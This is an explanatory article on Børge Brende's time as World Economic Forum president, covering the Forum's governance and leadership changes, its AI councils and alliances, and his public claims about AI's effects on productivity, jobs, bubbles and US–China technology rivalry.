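# Børge Brende as World Economic Forum president (2017–2026) and Brende's public statements on AI

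## Who is Børge Brende, and what did the Forum's president control?

Børge Brende, born in 1965, is a Norwegian politician and diplomat who was president of the World Economic Forum from October 2017 to February 2026. The Forum is a foundation in Geneva. Its best-known event is the Annual Meeting, which most people call Davos, after the Swiss town where business and political leaders gather for it every January.

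Artificial intelligence (AI) took up a growing share of the Forum's work during Brende's presidency, and he often spoke about it in relation to growth and jobs, rivalry between the United States and China, risk, and international rules. The Forum had unusually good access to governments and companies but could not make rules for either. For most of Brende's presidency, its most powerful figure was its founder, Klaus Schwab.

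### What the Forum is

Schwab started the Forum in 1971 as a management symposium, according to Swissinfo. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* lists six offices, including those in Geneva, Beijing and San Francisco, and 11 centres, each with its own initiatives and reports.

Membership, partnership and registration fees pay for the Forum's work, along with gifts from institutions and individuals, according to the notes to the World Economic Forum's *Financial statements*. A donor can tie a gift to a purpose, and the Forum then counts the money as income only as it spends it on that project. Two internal groups check whether partners and members are suitable and review projects. But this funding gives any president a commercial reason to stay on good terms with partner companies, including those that sell the technologies the president talks about.

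The Forum's ability to convene people depends on who is already involved, and the Board of Trustees, which oversees the foundation, is a fair sample of them. The World Economic Forum's *Leadership and Governance*, a web page from Brende's time as president, describes a board with half its seats for business and half for international organisations and civil society. The trustees then included the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization and the European Central Bank, as well as the president of Singapore. They also included the chief executives of the asset manager BlackRock, the software company Salesforce and the consultancy Accenture.

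None of this amounts to public authority. The Forum is a foundation under Swiss law. It has trustees and paying partners, unlike the World Trade Organization, whose member states have accepted its rules by treaty. Trustees who hold public office do not commit that office, since on the board they "do not represent any personal or professional interests". The Forum cannot bind a state or a company. Neither its status as a "recognized International Organization", as a biography of Schwab on the same web page calls it, nor the cooperation agreement it signed with the United Nations in 2019 gave it that power. It can invite people, host talks, run projects and publish. Agreements made at Davos take effect only if governments or companies act on them.

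### Brende's career before the presidency

Before becoming president, Brende was a career politician in Norway's Conservative Party, with a degree in economics, law and history. He sat in parliament from 1997 to 2009 and ran three ministries, all of which dealt with issues he later raised when talking about AI.

As environment minister from 2001 to 2004, Brende had to rule on an untested technology. An international research group wanted to release about 5.4 tonnes of liquid carbon dioxide some 800 metres down in the Norwegian Sea to study how it would behave. Norway's pollution regulator approved the experiment as small and unlikely to do significant harm. Greenpeace and WWF appealed, and Brende revoked the permit in August 2002. The ministry reasoned that such releases might conflict with international rules on the marine environment, and that states should settle the legal questions before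 anyone ran a test. Brende put international rules ahead of the experiment in this case, but one decision made under pressure from campaigners is too little evidence to establish his general view of technology.

Brende's work at the trade and industry ministry in 2004 and 2005 focused more on growth. He ran a programme called "A Simpler Norway" to reduce the regulatory burden on business, and the ministry oversaw an increase of about 30 percent in state funding for industrial research and development.

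Brende then led the Norwegian Red Cross from 2009 to 2011 and worked at the Forum as a managing director before returning to government as foreign minister in October 2013. While he was minister, Norway was a guarantor of the peace talks between Colombia's government and the FARC guerrillas. In 2015 he negotiated an interim agreement with Canada, Denmark, Russia and the United States to keep commercial fishing out of the international waters of the Arctic.

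Brende's history with China is the most relevant background to his later statements, which include remarks on China as a technology power. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese human rights activist then in prison, Beijing froze relations with Norway for six years. During a visit by Brende to Beijing in December 2016, the two governments announced that they were normalising diplomatic and political relations, and Brende said they would immediately resume negotiations on a free-trade agreement. He also had a longer connection with Chinese officials through the China Council for International Cooperation on Environment and Development, which advises the Chinese government. He had been its international vice-chair and still sat on its board as the Forum's president.

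### President and chair

The Forum has two top posts. The chair leads the Board of Trustees, which guards the foundation's mission and oversees its work. The president leads the Managing Board, the executive body that runs the Forum's activities, represents it to outsiders and reports to the trustees. Managing Board members hold executive responsibility collectively, so on paper the president was the most senior of several managers, not the sole decision-maker.

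The president was responsible for the programme of meetings, the work of the centres, and relations with governments and partner companies. Other members of the Managing Board ran much of this from day to day. According to a later edition of the World Economic Forum's *Leadership and Governance*, near the end of Brende's time Mirek Dušek handled global programming. Jeremy Jurgens ran the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the Forum's technology policy unit, and the Centre for Cybersecurity. Saadia Zahidi ran the centre that covers the economy and society. A Forum report on AI would normally come out of one of these centres. Brende answered for such a report as head of the Managing Board, but it is weak evidence of his own views.

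Brende's own role is easier to see in the Forum's relations with outsiders. In a statement the World Economic Forum published when he resigned, he singled out a record number of partners and contact with government leaders "like never before" as achievements.

The two posts changed hands at different times:

| Period | Chair | President |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to about January 2025 | Klaus Schwab, as executive chairman | Børge Brende |
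| About January to April 2025 | Klaus Schwab, without the executive role | Børge Brende, as president and CEO |
| April to August 2025 | Peter Brabeck-Letmathe (interim) | Børge Brende |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | Larry Fink and André Hoffmann (co-chairs) | Børge Brende |
| Since 26 February 2026 | Larry Fink and André Hoffmann (co-chairs) | Alois Zwinggi, at first as interim |
| From the second half of March 2027 | Christine Lagarde (due to start) | |

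### How executive power passed from Schwab to Brende

For roughly the first seven of his eight years as president, Brende had less independence than the formal description of the job suggests. As executive chairman, Schwab chaired the trustees, to whom Brende's Managing Board reported, and led the executive staff who managed the Forum's activities. The older governance page gives Brende's title as president, not president and chief executive. Schwab's influence on the Forum's technology work was also plain, since the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution shares its name with one of his books.

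In 2024 Schwab announced that he would step away from active leadership. He became board chair ahead of the January 2025 meeting in Davos, according to Devex's *Davos post-Schwab* (2026), and Brende became chief executive in full. Brende held that position for little more than a year. When the Forum launched programmes before 2025, Schwab therefore had at least as much say over them as Brende did.

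On 21 April 2025 the World Economic Forum (2025) announced that Schwab had stepped down as chair and as a trustee with immediate effect. The trustees had held an extraordinary meeting the day before, where they made the vice-chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, interim chair and set up a committee to search for a permanent one. Schwab, who was entering his 88th year, referred to his age in his statement. Devex reports that the resignation followed whistleblower allegations and an internal investigation. In August 2025 the board said it had found no evidence of material wrongdoing by Schwab.

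In August 2025 the chair went, again on an interim basis, not to Brende but to two sitting trustees, Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche. In a joint statement reported by The National (2025), they said they wanted the Forum to promote both open markets and national priorities, and to help spread prosperity more widely. Brende ran his last Davos meeting, in January 2026, under these co-chairs.

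### The resignation

On 30 January 2026 US authorities released files that included messages from 2018 and 2019 between Brende and Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Brende said he had not known about Epstein's crimes and that the two had met only at three formal dinners. He also said he had told the Forum about the contacts in 2019, when police arrested Epstein, but Schwab denied this.

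The Forum had outside lawyers review the matter. On 26 February 2026 co-chairs Fink and Hoffmann announced that the review was over and had found "no additional concerns beyond what has been previously disclosed". This finding covers only whether there were new concerns, not whether the contacts themselves were appropriate. The co-chairs did not list the earlier disclosures.

Brende resigned the same day. He did not mention Epstein in his statement. He wrote that he had decided to leave "after careful consideration", and that it was the right moment for the Forum to continue its work "without distractions". The co-chairs thanked him for his leadership during a period of reform and named Alois Zwinggi interim president and CEO.

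### Who runs the Forum now

Brende now heads Kvigtinden Advisory and no longer speaks for the Forum. His successor, Zwinggi, has held senior posts at the Forum since 2010, after more than 20 years at the building-materials company Holcim, according to the World Economic Forum's *Alois Zwinggi*. As a member of Brende's Managing Board, he was responsible for institutional operations and relations with Switzerland.

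It is not clear whether Zwinggi's appointment has become permanent. In February the co-chairs promised "a proper process to identify a permanent successor". In spring 2026 the World Economic Forum's *Our leadership and governance* still listed him as interim president and CEO. By September, the leadership list in its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) no longer included the word "interim", but this change alone does not confirm that the trustees have finished their search.

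The trustees have also been arguing about how to divide the power that Schwab once held. At a virtual meeting in late June 2026, the Forum's leaders proposed shrinking the board and giving more power to fewer people. The 28 trustees would not accept this, according to Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026). By August, Hoffmann planned to strengthen the board instead.

On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted unanimously to offer the post of chair to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank and a longtime trustee. Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reported that she leaves the bank on 7 February 2027 and is due to start at the Forum in the second half of March, on a date that still depends on the bank's procedures. Fink and Hoffmann stay on until then, so they will be in charge of the Davos meeting of 18 to 22 January. Hotz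 (2026), in *EZB-Präsidentin Christine Lagarde ist neue WEF-Chefin*, cites media reports that Lagarde is interested in running in France's presidential election in April, and notes that a win would leave the Forum looking for another chair within about two months.

Some outlets have given Lagarde the wrong title in English. The Brussels Times' *Christine Lagarde elected president of World Economic Forum* (2026) is one example, although the article also mentions her election as "chair". The mistake is easy to make because German and French speakers commonly call the person who chairs a board by their word for "president". Hotz, writing in German, calls both Schwab and Lagarde president in this sense. Zwinggi holds Brende's old post. In a news story from after 26 February 2026, "the WEF president" should therefore mean Zwinggi, or Lagarde if the title was mistranslated, but not Brende.

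## What did the Forum do on AI under Brende?

The Forum's technology work was already under way when Brende became president. It announced its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution on 10 October 2016 (World Economic Forum, *New Forum Center to Advance Global Cooperation on Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2016). The centre opened in San Francisco on 24 March 2017 (Cheney, *Why the World Economic Forum launched a 'do tank'*, 2017), about six months before Brende took office. "Fourth industrial revolution" is Schwab's term for a wave of technologies, including AI, robotics and biotechnology, that develop together and feed into one another.

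Over the next eight years the Forum added national centres and set up a series of AI groups, each larger than the last. They mainly produced reports and recommendations.

### The centre and its network

The San Francisco centre drafted policies with companies and officials, found a government willing to try them, and offered the results to other countries. In July 2018 the Forum announced a centre in Tokyo, the first outside the United States, with centres in India and China due to follow that year (World Economic Forum, *Japan to Take Lead in Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2018). By 23 January 2019 the World Economic Forum (2019) counted more than 80 companies and over 20 governments in the network.

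AI was then one of the Forum's many subjects, which included blockchain, self-driving vehicles and precision medicine. Staff were preparing guidance on AI for company boards, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI that the United Kingdom had agreed to pilot. In 2019, the most concrete result the Forum could point to was having helped Rwanda write its drone regulation.

The number of centres is unclear. Brende put it at 22 in the 2024–2025 annual report. The Forum launched five more at Davos in January 2026, but its next annual report gives 23, and the World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* gives 24. Some centres must have closed or left, or the Forum changed how it counts them. Medellín was among the new centres of 2024–2025, although a World Economic Forum press list shows that the Forum had announced the opening of a centre there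 by early May 2019.

The centres are also independent organisations, so their work is not simply the Forum's own. The Forum's partner for the Paris centre, for example, is VivaTech, a technology trade fair. The World Economic Forum (2025) announced the centre on 27 February 2025 as the network's first in Europe to focus on AI innovation.

### The council of 2019 and the alliance of 2021

On 29 May 2019 the Forum set up six councils to advise on technology policy, including one for AI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google China, co-chaired the AI council, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global AI council to address governance gaps*. Its members included IBM, government ministers from the United Kingdom, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks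 from technology.

A larger group, the Global AI Action Alliance, followed on 28 January 2021, according to Bizcommunity's *Product design to racial justice*. It had over 100 member organisations and was meant to find and spread good tools for ethical AI. The World Economic Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021) names Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, as co-chairs.

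Dhar's foundation also funded the alliance with a $500,000 grant, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*. That is a small budget for so many members. The steering committee was broader than the choice of co-chairs suggests, since it included the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, who led the International Trade Union Confederation.

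### The AI Governance Alliance

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the Forum turned its attention to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. On 15 June 2023 it launched the AI Governance Alliance, which grew out of a summit on generative AI earlier that year (World Economic Forum, 2023). The Alliance's three areas of work were safe systems, responsible applications, and governance and regulation. It aimed to discuss these and to "formulate and implement practical recommendations". The four outside endorsements in the launch announcement came from Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, all large technology companies.

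The Forum justified the Alliance by arguing that governments could not keep up by themselves. Its *We must come together to ensure an AI future* (2023) called the efforts of the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and others promising, "but alone they are not enough".

The Forum held an AI governance summit in San Francisco that November. In the World Economic Forum transcript of one session, a speaker from OpenAI refers to the company's developer conference as having taken place the week before, which puts the session in the middle of the month. The panellists disagreed about what to govern first:

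- David Robinson of OpenAI spoke about chemical and biological weapons, and about keeping systems smarter than people under human control.
- Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, replied that biased hiring tools, police surveillance and deepfakes were already doing harm, and that companies and governments could act on them now.
- Khalfan Belhoul of the Dubai Future Foundation thought it a mistake to try to govern AI in general, and wanted rules for particular uses in particular sectors.
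- Xue Lan of Tsinghua University described China as doing both, with broad principles from the top and specific rules for data, algorithms and fields such as medicine.

### One output: the papers of January 2024

The Alliance published its first three papers on 18 January 2024, during Davos, one for each area of work. IBM and Accenture were its "knowledge partners" and led it with the Forum, according to *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*, a notice from the Technical University of Munich. IBM sells AI, and Accenture is a consultancy that helps clients install it.

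The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mainly argues that the world needs a joint effort to widen access to AI, which could otherwise deepen digital divides. The more technical safety paper, *Presidio AI Framework*, divides responsibility for a generative model among those who create, adapt and use it. It also recommends looking for risks and adding safeguards early in development, when problems are easier to fix than after release.

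There is little evidence that anyone adopted these papers. In a launch statement published by the World Economic Forum (2024), the United Arab Emirates called its work with the Alliance "instrumental" in spreading the benefits of AI and promised a roadmap for AI and the digital economy. It expressed support for the Alliance but did not commit to following any of the papers. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*, the group's web page, gives its membership as 603 people from more than 500 organisations and lists its reports, but does not name a government or company that has adopted one.

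### From governance to adoption

The same page dates the Alliance's later publications. Those from Brende's presidency are:

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* | Policy and regulation |
| December 2024 | *Navigating the AI Frontier* | Introduction to AI agents |
| January 2025 | *Industries in the Intelligent Age*; *Blueprint for Intelligent Economies* | Adoption by industry; regional competitiveness |
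| September 2025 | *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* | Responsible AI in practice |
| November 2025 | *AI Agents in Action* | Evaluating and governing agents |
| December 2025 | *From Paradox to Progress* | AI and energy |
| January 2026 | *Proof over Promise*; *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* | Results of adoption; national investment |

The Forum continued to work on AI governance, but from 2025 more of its work was about helping companies and countries use AI and compete. The Alliance now has seven workstreams, according to the World Economic Forum's *Initiatives*, and only two have governance in their descriptions. The others cover subjects such as the transformation of industries, companies built around AI, and energy.

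The Forum has also renamed the AI Governance Alliance the AI Global Alliance. The alliance belongs to the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence, which is separate from the Paris centre of almost the same name. The old name still appears in the Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025*, published in September 2025, and the new one in the report published a year later, so the change could have come shortly before or after Brende's resignation.

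### AI at Davos

The Annual Meeting's official themes are a poor guide to how much of each meeting was about AI. The 2024 theme was "Rebuilding Trust", though AI was one of four main subjects in the programme. The Forum referred to AI in the 2025 theme, "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age", but not in the 2026 theme, "A Spirit of Dialogue".

The Forum's launches at each meeting are better evidence than the theme, and they show that AI had become a regular part of the meeting. In 2024 the Alliance presented its three papers. On 21 January 2025 it presented nine reports on AI in different industries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Advancing AI Transformation* (2025), and introduced a programme called MINDS to find and promote AI projects that work. In 2026 the Forum published two more AI reports and launched the five new centres in France, the United Kingdom, India and the United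 Arab Emirates. The centres cover AI, frontier technologies, energy and cyber resilience, according to Business Report (2026).

### Brende's part in this

For most of this period, people other than Brende presented the Forum's AI work. Murat Sönmez, who then ran the centre network, did so in January 2019. Schwab did so at the launch of the 2021 alliance, according to Finextra's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance for responsible AI*. Jeremy Jurgens, who later ran the technology centre, introduced the AI Governance Alliance in 2023, and the announcement does not mention Brende.

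Below Jurgens's level, the World Economic Forum leadership list for 2024–2025 has Stephan Mergenthaler as head of artificial intelligence and Cathy Li as head of AI, data and the metaverse. Li now runs the Centre for AI Excellence and oversees the Alliance, according to the Forum's *Cathy Li*.

Brende became more visible in this work once he was chief executive as well as president. In Imperial College London's *Imperial and World Economic Forum announce new Centre for AI-Driven Innovation*, he welcomed the network's first British centre, which the Forum set up with a university and a government department. He also spoke for the Forum when it launched the five centres in January 2026, saying they reflected "the value of bringing governments, industry and experts together around shared technology challenges".

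None of these announcements describes a decision by Brende to start, fund or reshape an AI programme. As head of the Managing Board, he presumably approved the larger programmes, but how much he changed them is unknown. In the Forum's 2026 annual report, his successor, Zwinggi, credited him with starting work to strengthen the institution internally but did not single out AI.

### The argument over company influence

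Multistakeholder governance means that governments, companies and civil society make rules or norms through talks, rather than states doing so alone. Critics say that companies that also fund the host organisation get too much say over the rules for their own products. The leadership of the Forum's AI groups gives this argument some support. Microsoft's president co-chaired the 2019 council, IBM's chief executive co-chaired the 2021 alliance, and IBM then helped to lead the AI Governance Alliance. Trade unionists, UN agencies and campaigners also took part, but companies were more often in charge.

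Critics raised the same objection to the Forum's partnership with the United Nations. In June 2019 Schwab met António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, in New York for the signing of an agreement meant to speed up work on the UN's development goals. One of its six areas was digital cooperation, which included standards for governing digital technology. Several hundred civil society organisations then signed an open letter asking Guterres to end the agreement. Although it gave the Forum no formal power, they argued that it gave big companies privileged access to the UN and weakened a body that is supposed to answer to its member states.

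Brende answered this kind of criticism by saying that the Forum exists to provide a trusted space for dialogue. "We are not supposed to be like an echo chamber of consensus," he said as he closed the 2026 meeting, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Closing Remarks* (2026). He also described strong disagreement as acceptable.

The San Francisco session fits that description, but a Davos session on AI governance on 22 January 2025 fits it less well. The panellists were the heads of IBM and the French AI company Mistral and ministers from France and Saudi Arabia, with no one from a campaign group or trade union. According to Digital Watch's *State of Play* (2025), the panel largely agreed on light regulation based on risk. Krishna of IBM said regulators too often turn a scalpel into a sledgehammer, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral wanted rules for applications rather than for the underlying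 models, which Mistral builds. Krishna also warned against regulatory capture, where companies bend regulation to suit themselves, and remarked that the governments and companies on stage might be "remarkably more in alignment than against each other".

Brende's defence also leaves out part of what the Forum does. Its technology centre went beyond providing a place to talk when it drafted guidelines for governments and recruited countries to pilot them. Brende also wanted companies to do more than talk. In his statement in the *Preface* to the 2024–2025 annual report, he wrote that the private sector would need to take "an activist role, championing or co-developing solutions alongside governments".

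## What did Brende say AI would do to growth, jobs and markets?

Early in his presidency, Brende talked about AI mainly as a reason to retrain workers. By the end, he was describing it as the main support for the world economy and said it could raise productivity (output per hour worked) by 10% in a decade. He also warned of an AI bubble and of job losses in office work. Most of these statements date from his last months in office.

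| Date | Occasion | Main economic claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Press interview in New Delhi | Countries need skills and infrastructure to gain from AI and robots |
| April 2019 | Article on the Forum's website | Governments and companies should share the cost of retraining |
| 28 April 2024 | CNBC interview at a Forum conference in Saudi Arabia | Trade drives growth |
| 3–4 October 2025 | Business school symposium in Lausanne | New technologies will drive growth for decades |
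| Mid-October 2025 | Forum meetings in Dubai | AI could raise global productivity by 10% in a decade, and will disrupt jobs |
| 2 November 2025 (published) | Interview with the news agency dpa in Berlin | AI investment is fuelling growth but may create a bubble |
| 5 November 2025 | Remarks to reporters in São Paulo | AI, crypto and debt bubbles are possible, and office jobs are at risk |
| January 2026 | Interviews before and during Davos | AI investment is the main reason the economy has held up |

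### From skills and trade to AI

In the New Delhi interview in ThePrint's *India's young could give it an edge in the fourth industrial revolution*, Brende said India's many young people would be an advantage if they had the right education and skills. AI came up in a list with robots, 3D printing and blockchain.

In the World Economic Forum's *We need a reskilling revolution. Here's how to make it happen* (2019), Brende cited the Forum's 2018 jobs report, which forecast that 20 large economies would lose 75 million jobs by 2022 and might gain 133 million new ones. He wrote that moving 95% of at-risk American workers into new jobs could cost more than $34 billion, and that companies could profitably retrain only about a quarter of those workers. If companies worked together they could reach 45%, and with government help as many as 77%.

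In April 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT came out, AI was still not central to Brende's account of growth. Ma (2024), in *Global debt hasn't been this bad since the Napoleonic Wars*, reports that Brende put world growth at about 3.2%, below its earlier trend of 4%, and saw a risk of a slow decade like the 1970s. His remedy was to keep trading and avoid trade wars, because "trade was the engine of growth for decades." Ma's report of the interview does not mention AI.

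Eighteen months later Brende used almost the same words about technology. In Lausanne he told David Bach, president of the business school IMD, that new technologies "will be the driver of growth for decades", according to Bach (2025). By January 2026 he was arguing that world trade was growing more slowly while investment in technology was becoming a new engine of growth, according to an interview summarised in Business Today's *Børge Brende WEF President On How Conflict, Cooperation And Growth Coexist* (2026).

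### The 10% claim

Brende used the 10% figure at least three times. He cited it at the Doha Forum in December 2024, according to The Sociable, and again in Dubai, where The Sun reports it as a projection for global productivity. He was more tentative in Berlin, telling dpa, "We could even see productivity gains of 10% in the coming decade." That interview appears in Daily Sabah's *New WEF head warns of potential AI, crypto bubbles* (2025). None of these reports gives a source for the number.

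A 10% rise in productivity over ten years is about 0.96% a year, compounded. Brende did not make clear whether this was all the productivity growth he expected or an addition to growth that would happen anyway, which makes a large difference.

Brende presumably meant that AI would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, since he was explaining why AI would make the world richer. If he meant total growth, he was predicting a poor decade, at least by American standards. US output per hour grew at an annualised 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the economist Frey (2026) in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*. Adding a percentage point is a much bolder claim, because it would bring US productivity growth to about 2.8% a year, close to the roughly 3% of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when computers and the internet spread through the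 economy. Frey doubts that AI will match even that short boom.

The International Monetary Fund is also more cautious than Brende. Letzing and Shine's *We asked leaders at Davos 2026, how can we unlock new sources* reports that its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI's effect on global growth could be between 0.1% and 0.8%. If these are percentage points a year, they add up to between 1% and 8% over a decade, so Brende's figure is above that range. The comparison is rough because Georgieva was talking about total output, not output per hour.

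Other forecasters are more optimistic. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could increase GDP by 15%. It also reports that AI makes software developers 21% more efficient and call centres 14% more productive. Gains in particular jobs do not carry over directly to a whole economy, and fewer than 6% of American firms were then using AI in production.

US productivity figures for 2025 did not show a clear jump. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, and it shows growth of only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. It is too early to rule out a ten-year forecast on this evidence. In January 2026, chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum (2026) expected meaningful gains in the biggest economies within a year or two, a claim that people can check sooner.

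### Was AI investment holding up the economy?

In January 2026 Brende told a Swiss newspaper that the economy was "holding up very well", "mainly thanks to the huge investments in artificial intelligence and related technologies". Asianet Newsable's *WEF CEO touts AI resilience, warns of global debt before Davos meet* (2026) carries excerpts from the interview. At a press briefing on 13 January he said he expected growth of more than 3% that year, according to Zinio. Editorji's *Economic resilience fuels optimism despite geopolitical turmoil* (2026) reports that when CNN asked him a week later what made him optimistic, he answered with one word, "economy".

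This is different from the 10% claim. Spending on data centres and chips counts towards GDP when companies build and install them, whether or not they make anyone more productive. AI investment could therefore support the economy for several years and still turn out to be a waste of money.

Brende was probably right that AI investment helped the economy, but his "mainly" is harder to support. Georgieva gave four reasons at Davos for the economy's resilience: enthusiasm about AI, adaptable companies, trade tensions that did less harm than expected, and sensible decisions by central banks and finance ministries.

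In the Swiss interview, Brende also cited scientists who think AI could compress two decades of research into two or three years. If they are right, a forecast of a 10% rise in productivity over a decade might be too low.

### The bubble warnings

Brende raised the possibility of a bubble at all four of his appearances in October and November 2025. In Lausanne he noted that many AI companies had yet to produce returns, and compared worries about overvaluation in AI and crypto with the dotcom bubble of the early 2000s. He added that a bubble can speed up lasting change, as the dotcom boom sped up the shift to today's digital economy. In Dubai he said there "will always be bubbles" (Reynolds, 2025, *World Economic Forum chief urges governments to better prepare for next recession*).

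Brende's best-known comment on a possible AI bubble came in the dpa interview. "This year has seen $500 billion of investments in AI alone," he said, so people could worry that bubbles were developing in AI or crypto. He thought investors would need to be patient, but he still expected the new technologies to drive growth. It is unclear what the $500 billion covers, because he gave roughly the same figure for the United States alone in Lausanne and for the whole world in Dubai.

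Three days after dpa published the interview, Brende warned of a third possible bubble, in debt. According to Griffin, in *World Economic Forum chief warns of three possible 'bubbles' in global economy*, he told reporters in São Paulo that governments had not owed so much since 1945. Debt had worried him for longer than AI had. In Dubai, he said governments came through the 2008 financial crisis and Covid because they could afford to spend, but many now lacked the "ammunition" for another recession.

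Brende said only that bubbles "may" or "could possibly" develop, and he did not say when one might burst, so none of these remarks was a forecast. Investors were already worried about an AI bubble when he spoke in Dubai, and technology shares were falling sharply when he spoke in São Paulo.

His warning about debt has become more relevant to AI since then. At Davos in January 2026, Christine Lagarde said debt was not the main source of money for AI. In another session, Gilles Moëc, chief economist of the insurer AXA, said technology companies were starting to borrow for investments they used to pay for out of profits, though their debts were still very low. He said this needed monitoring in 2026 but did not call it unsustainable. The chief economists in the World Economic Forum survey broadly expected US AI shares to fall. Jianguang Shen, chief economist of the Chinese online retailer JD.com,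 pointed out that a year earlier people had also seen the bursting of an AI bubble as a key risk, and it had not happened.

The investment will pay off only if customers also find AI worth paying for. Only one in eight chief executives surveyed by the consultancy PwC believed that AI was both lowering costs and bringing in more revenue, according to Dawn's *'Jobs, jobs, jobs' the AI mantra in Davos* (2026). Some companies at Davos did report large savings. The bank BNY said AI had cut the research needed to take on a new client from two days to 10 minutes. But the survey result gave Brende good reason to tell investors to be patient.

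### Office jobs and the "Rust Belt"

In Dubai, Brende said AI would inevitably disrupt jobs over the next few years, but that "we will figure out completely new things to do". In São Paulo, he said that in the worst case, big cities with many back offices could become a new "Rust Belt", the American name for industrial regions that declined when their factories closed. AI could replace white-collar workers there more easily than others, he said, pointing to recent job cuts at Amazon and Nestlé.

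Those cuts are weak evidence because a company can blame AI for layoffs it wanted to make for other reasons. Two executives at Davos said companies would do this, according to Dawn.

Other business leaders at the meeting disagreed widely about jobs. *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout* (Shontell, 2026) reports predictions ranging from the replacement of every job to a net increase over the next decade. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought software engineers would be obsolete in six to 12 months. The chief executive of an Asian technology company expected jobs to fall steeply and then recover steeply, which is close to what Brende seemed to have in mind.

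The Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* is more optimistic than Brende's worst case. It projects that the world will gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million between 2025 and 2030, a net increase of 78 million. The researchers asked more than 1,000 employers, with over 14 million workers between them, which roles they expected to grow or shrink, then applied the answers to employment statistics covering many more workers. The result depends on what employers, many of them large, expected before AI agents were in wide use.

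These figures also include changes due to ageing populations, the green transition and economic conditions, not just AI. For AI and information processing alone, the report projects 11 million new jobs and 9 million lost ones. The World Economic Forum blurred this distinction in its blurb for a Davos 2026 session, which warned in a passage on AI's effects that 92 million jobs could vanish by 2030. The blurb names no source, but the number matches the report's total for jobs lost to all causes.

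### Who would get the gains?

Brende responded to fears of job losses by saying that new technology has always raised productivity in the end, and that productivity is "the only way over time to increase prosperity". "Then you can pay people better salaries," he said in São Paulo.

Higher productivity lets employers afford higher pay but does not oblige them to offer it. Average pay per hour is output per hour multiplied by workers' share of income. If productivity rises by 10% and workers' share stays at 50%, their pay also rises by 10%. If their share falls from 50% to about 45.5%, their pay does not rise, and the owners of companies get the whole gain.

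Union leaders made a similar objection at Davos. Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, said companies were selling AI as a productivity tool, "which often means doing more with fewer workers". Luc Triangle of the International Trade Union Confederation said workers see AI as a threat when they have little say in how employers introduce it. Brende told dpa that "we will also need to make sure" the benefits trickle down, but he did not say how in the published interview. He was much more concrete in his 2019 article, which gave costs and targets for retraining, although a newspaper interview leaves less room for detail.

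Some evidence supports Brende. Georgieva described IMF research which found that total employment rises by 1.3% when the number of higher-skilled workers rises by 1%. Better-paid people spend more in local restaurants and shops, which then hire more staff. But this depends on workers getting the skills. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that wages for AI roles have risen by 27% since 2019 and that workers are not learning AI skills as fast as businesses need them. Beginners may lose out most. Nela Richardson, chief economist of the payroll company ADP, warned at Davos that AI can already do many of the tasks people used to do in their first jobs.

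In the United States, labour's share of income has fallen since about 2000, so average pay has grown more slowly than output per hour. The decline began long before the current AI boom, but it is a recent case in which workers did not get the full benefit of higher productivity.

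## What did Brende say about US–China rivalry, AI risk and international rules?

Brende saw the rivalry between the United States and China as mainly a contest over technology, and he expected the winner to become the world's most powerful country. He also wanted the two governments to agree on rules for AI. These positions are hard to combine, because the more a country stands to gain from coming first, the less willing it will be to accept limits. Brende recognised this problem, but he mostly hoped that both sides would recognise their own interests.

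### The contest over technology

In the dpa interview that Daily Sabah ran in November 2025, Brende called the competition between the United States and China "basically a competition for hegemony or dominance in technology". He listed quantum computing, superintelligence, AI, self-driving vehicles and synthetic biology, and predicted that the country that led in these would "also be the most powerful nation coming out of this century".

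He had made a similar argument in April 2024 on *Shaping a better world*, a podcast by DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses technical risks. He said that the United States produced about 25% of world output and China about 20%, and that big nations knew the most prosperous countries of the century would be those "on top of these new technologies".

Brende sometimes described a larger group of leading powers. At a business summit in New Delhi in August 2023, he spoke of a "G3" of the United States, China and India, according to *India, US and China will lead the New World Order* (Mishra, 2023). By the dpa interview, he had added Europe to make a "G4". The G3 was a forecast about economic weight, since Brende expected India to become the third-largest economy. It did not imply that he thought India was level with the other two in AI.

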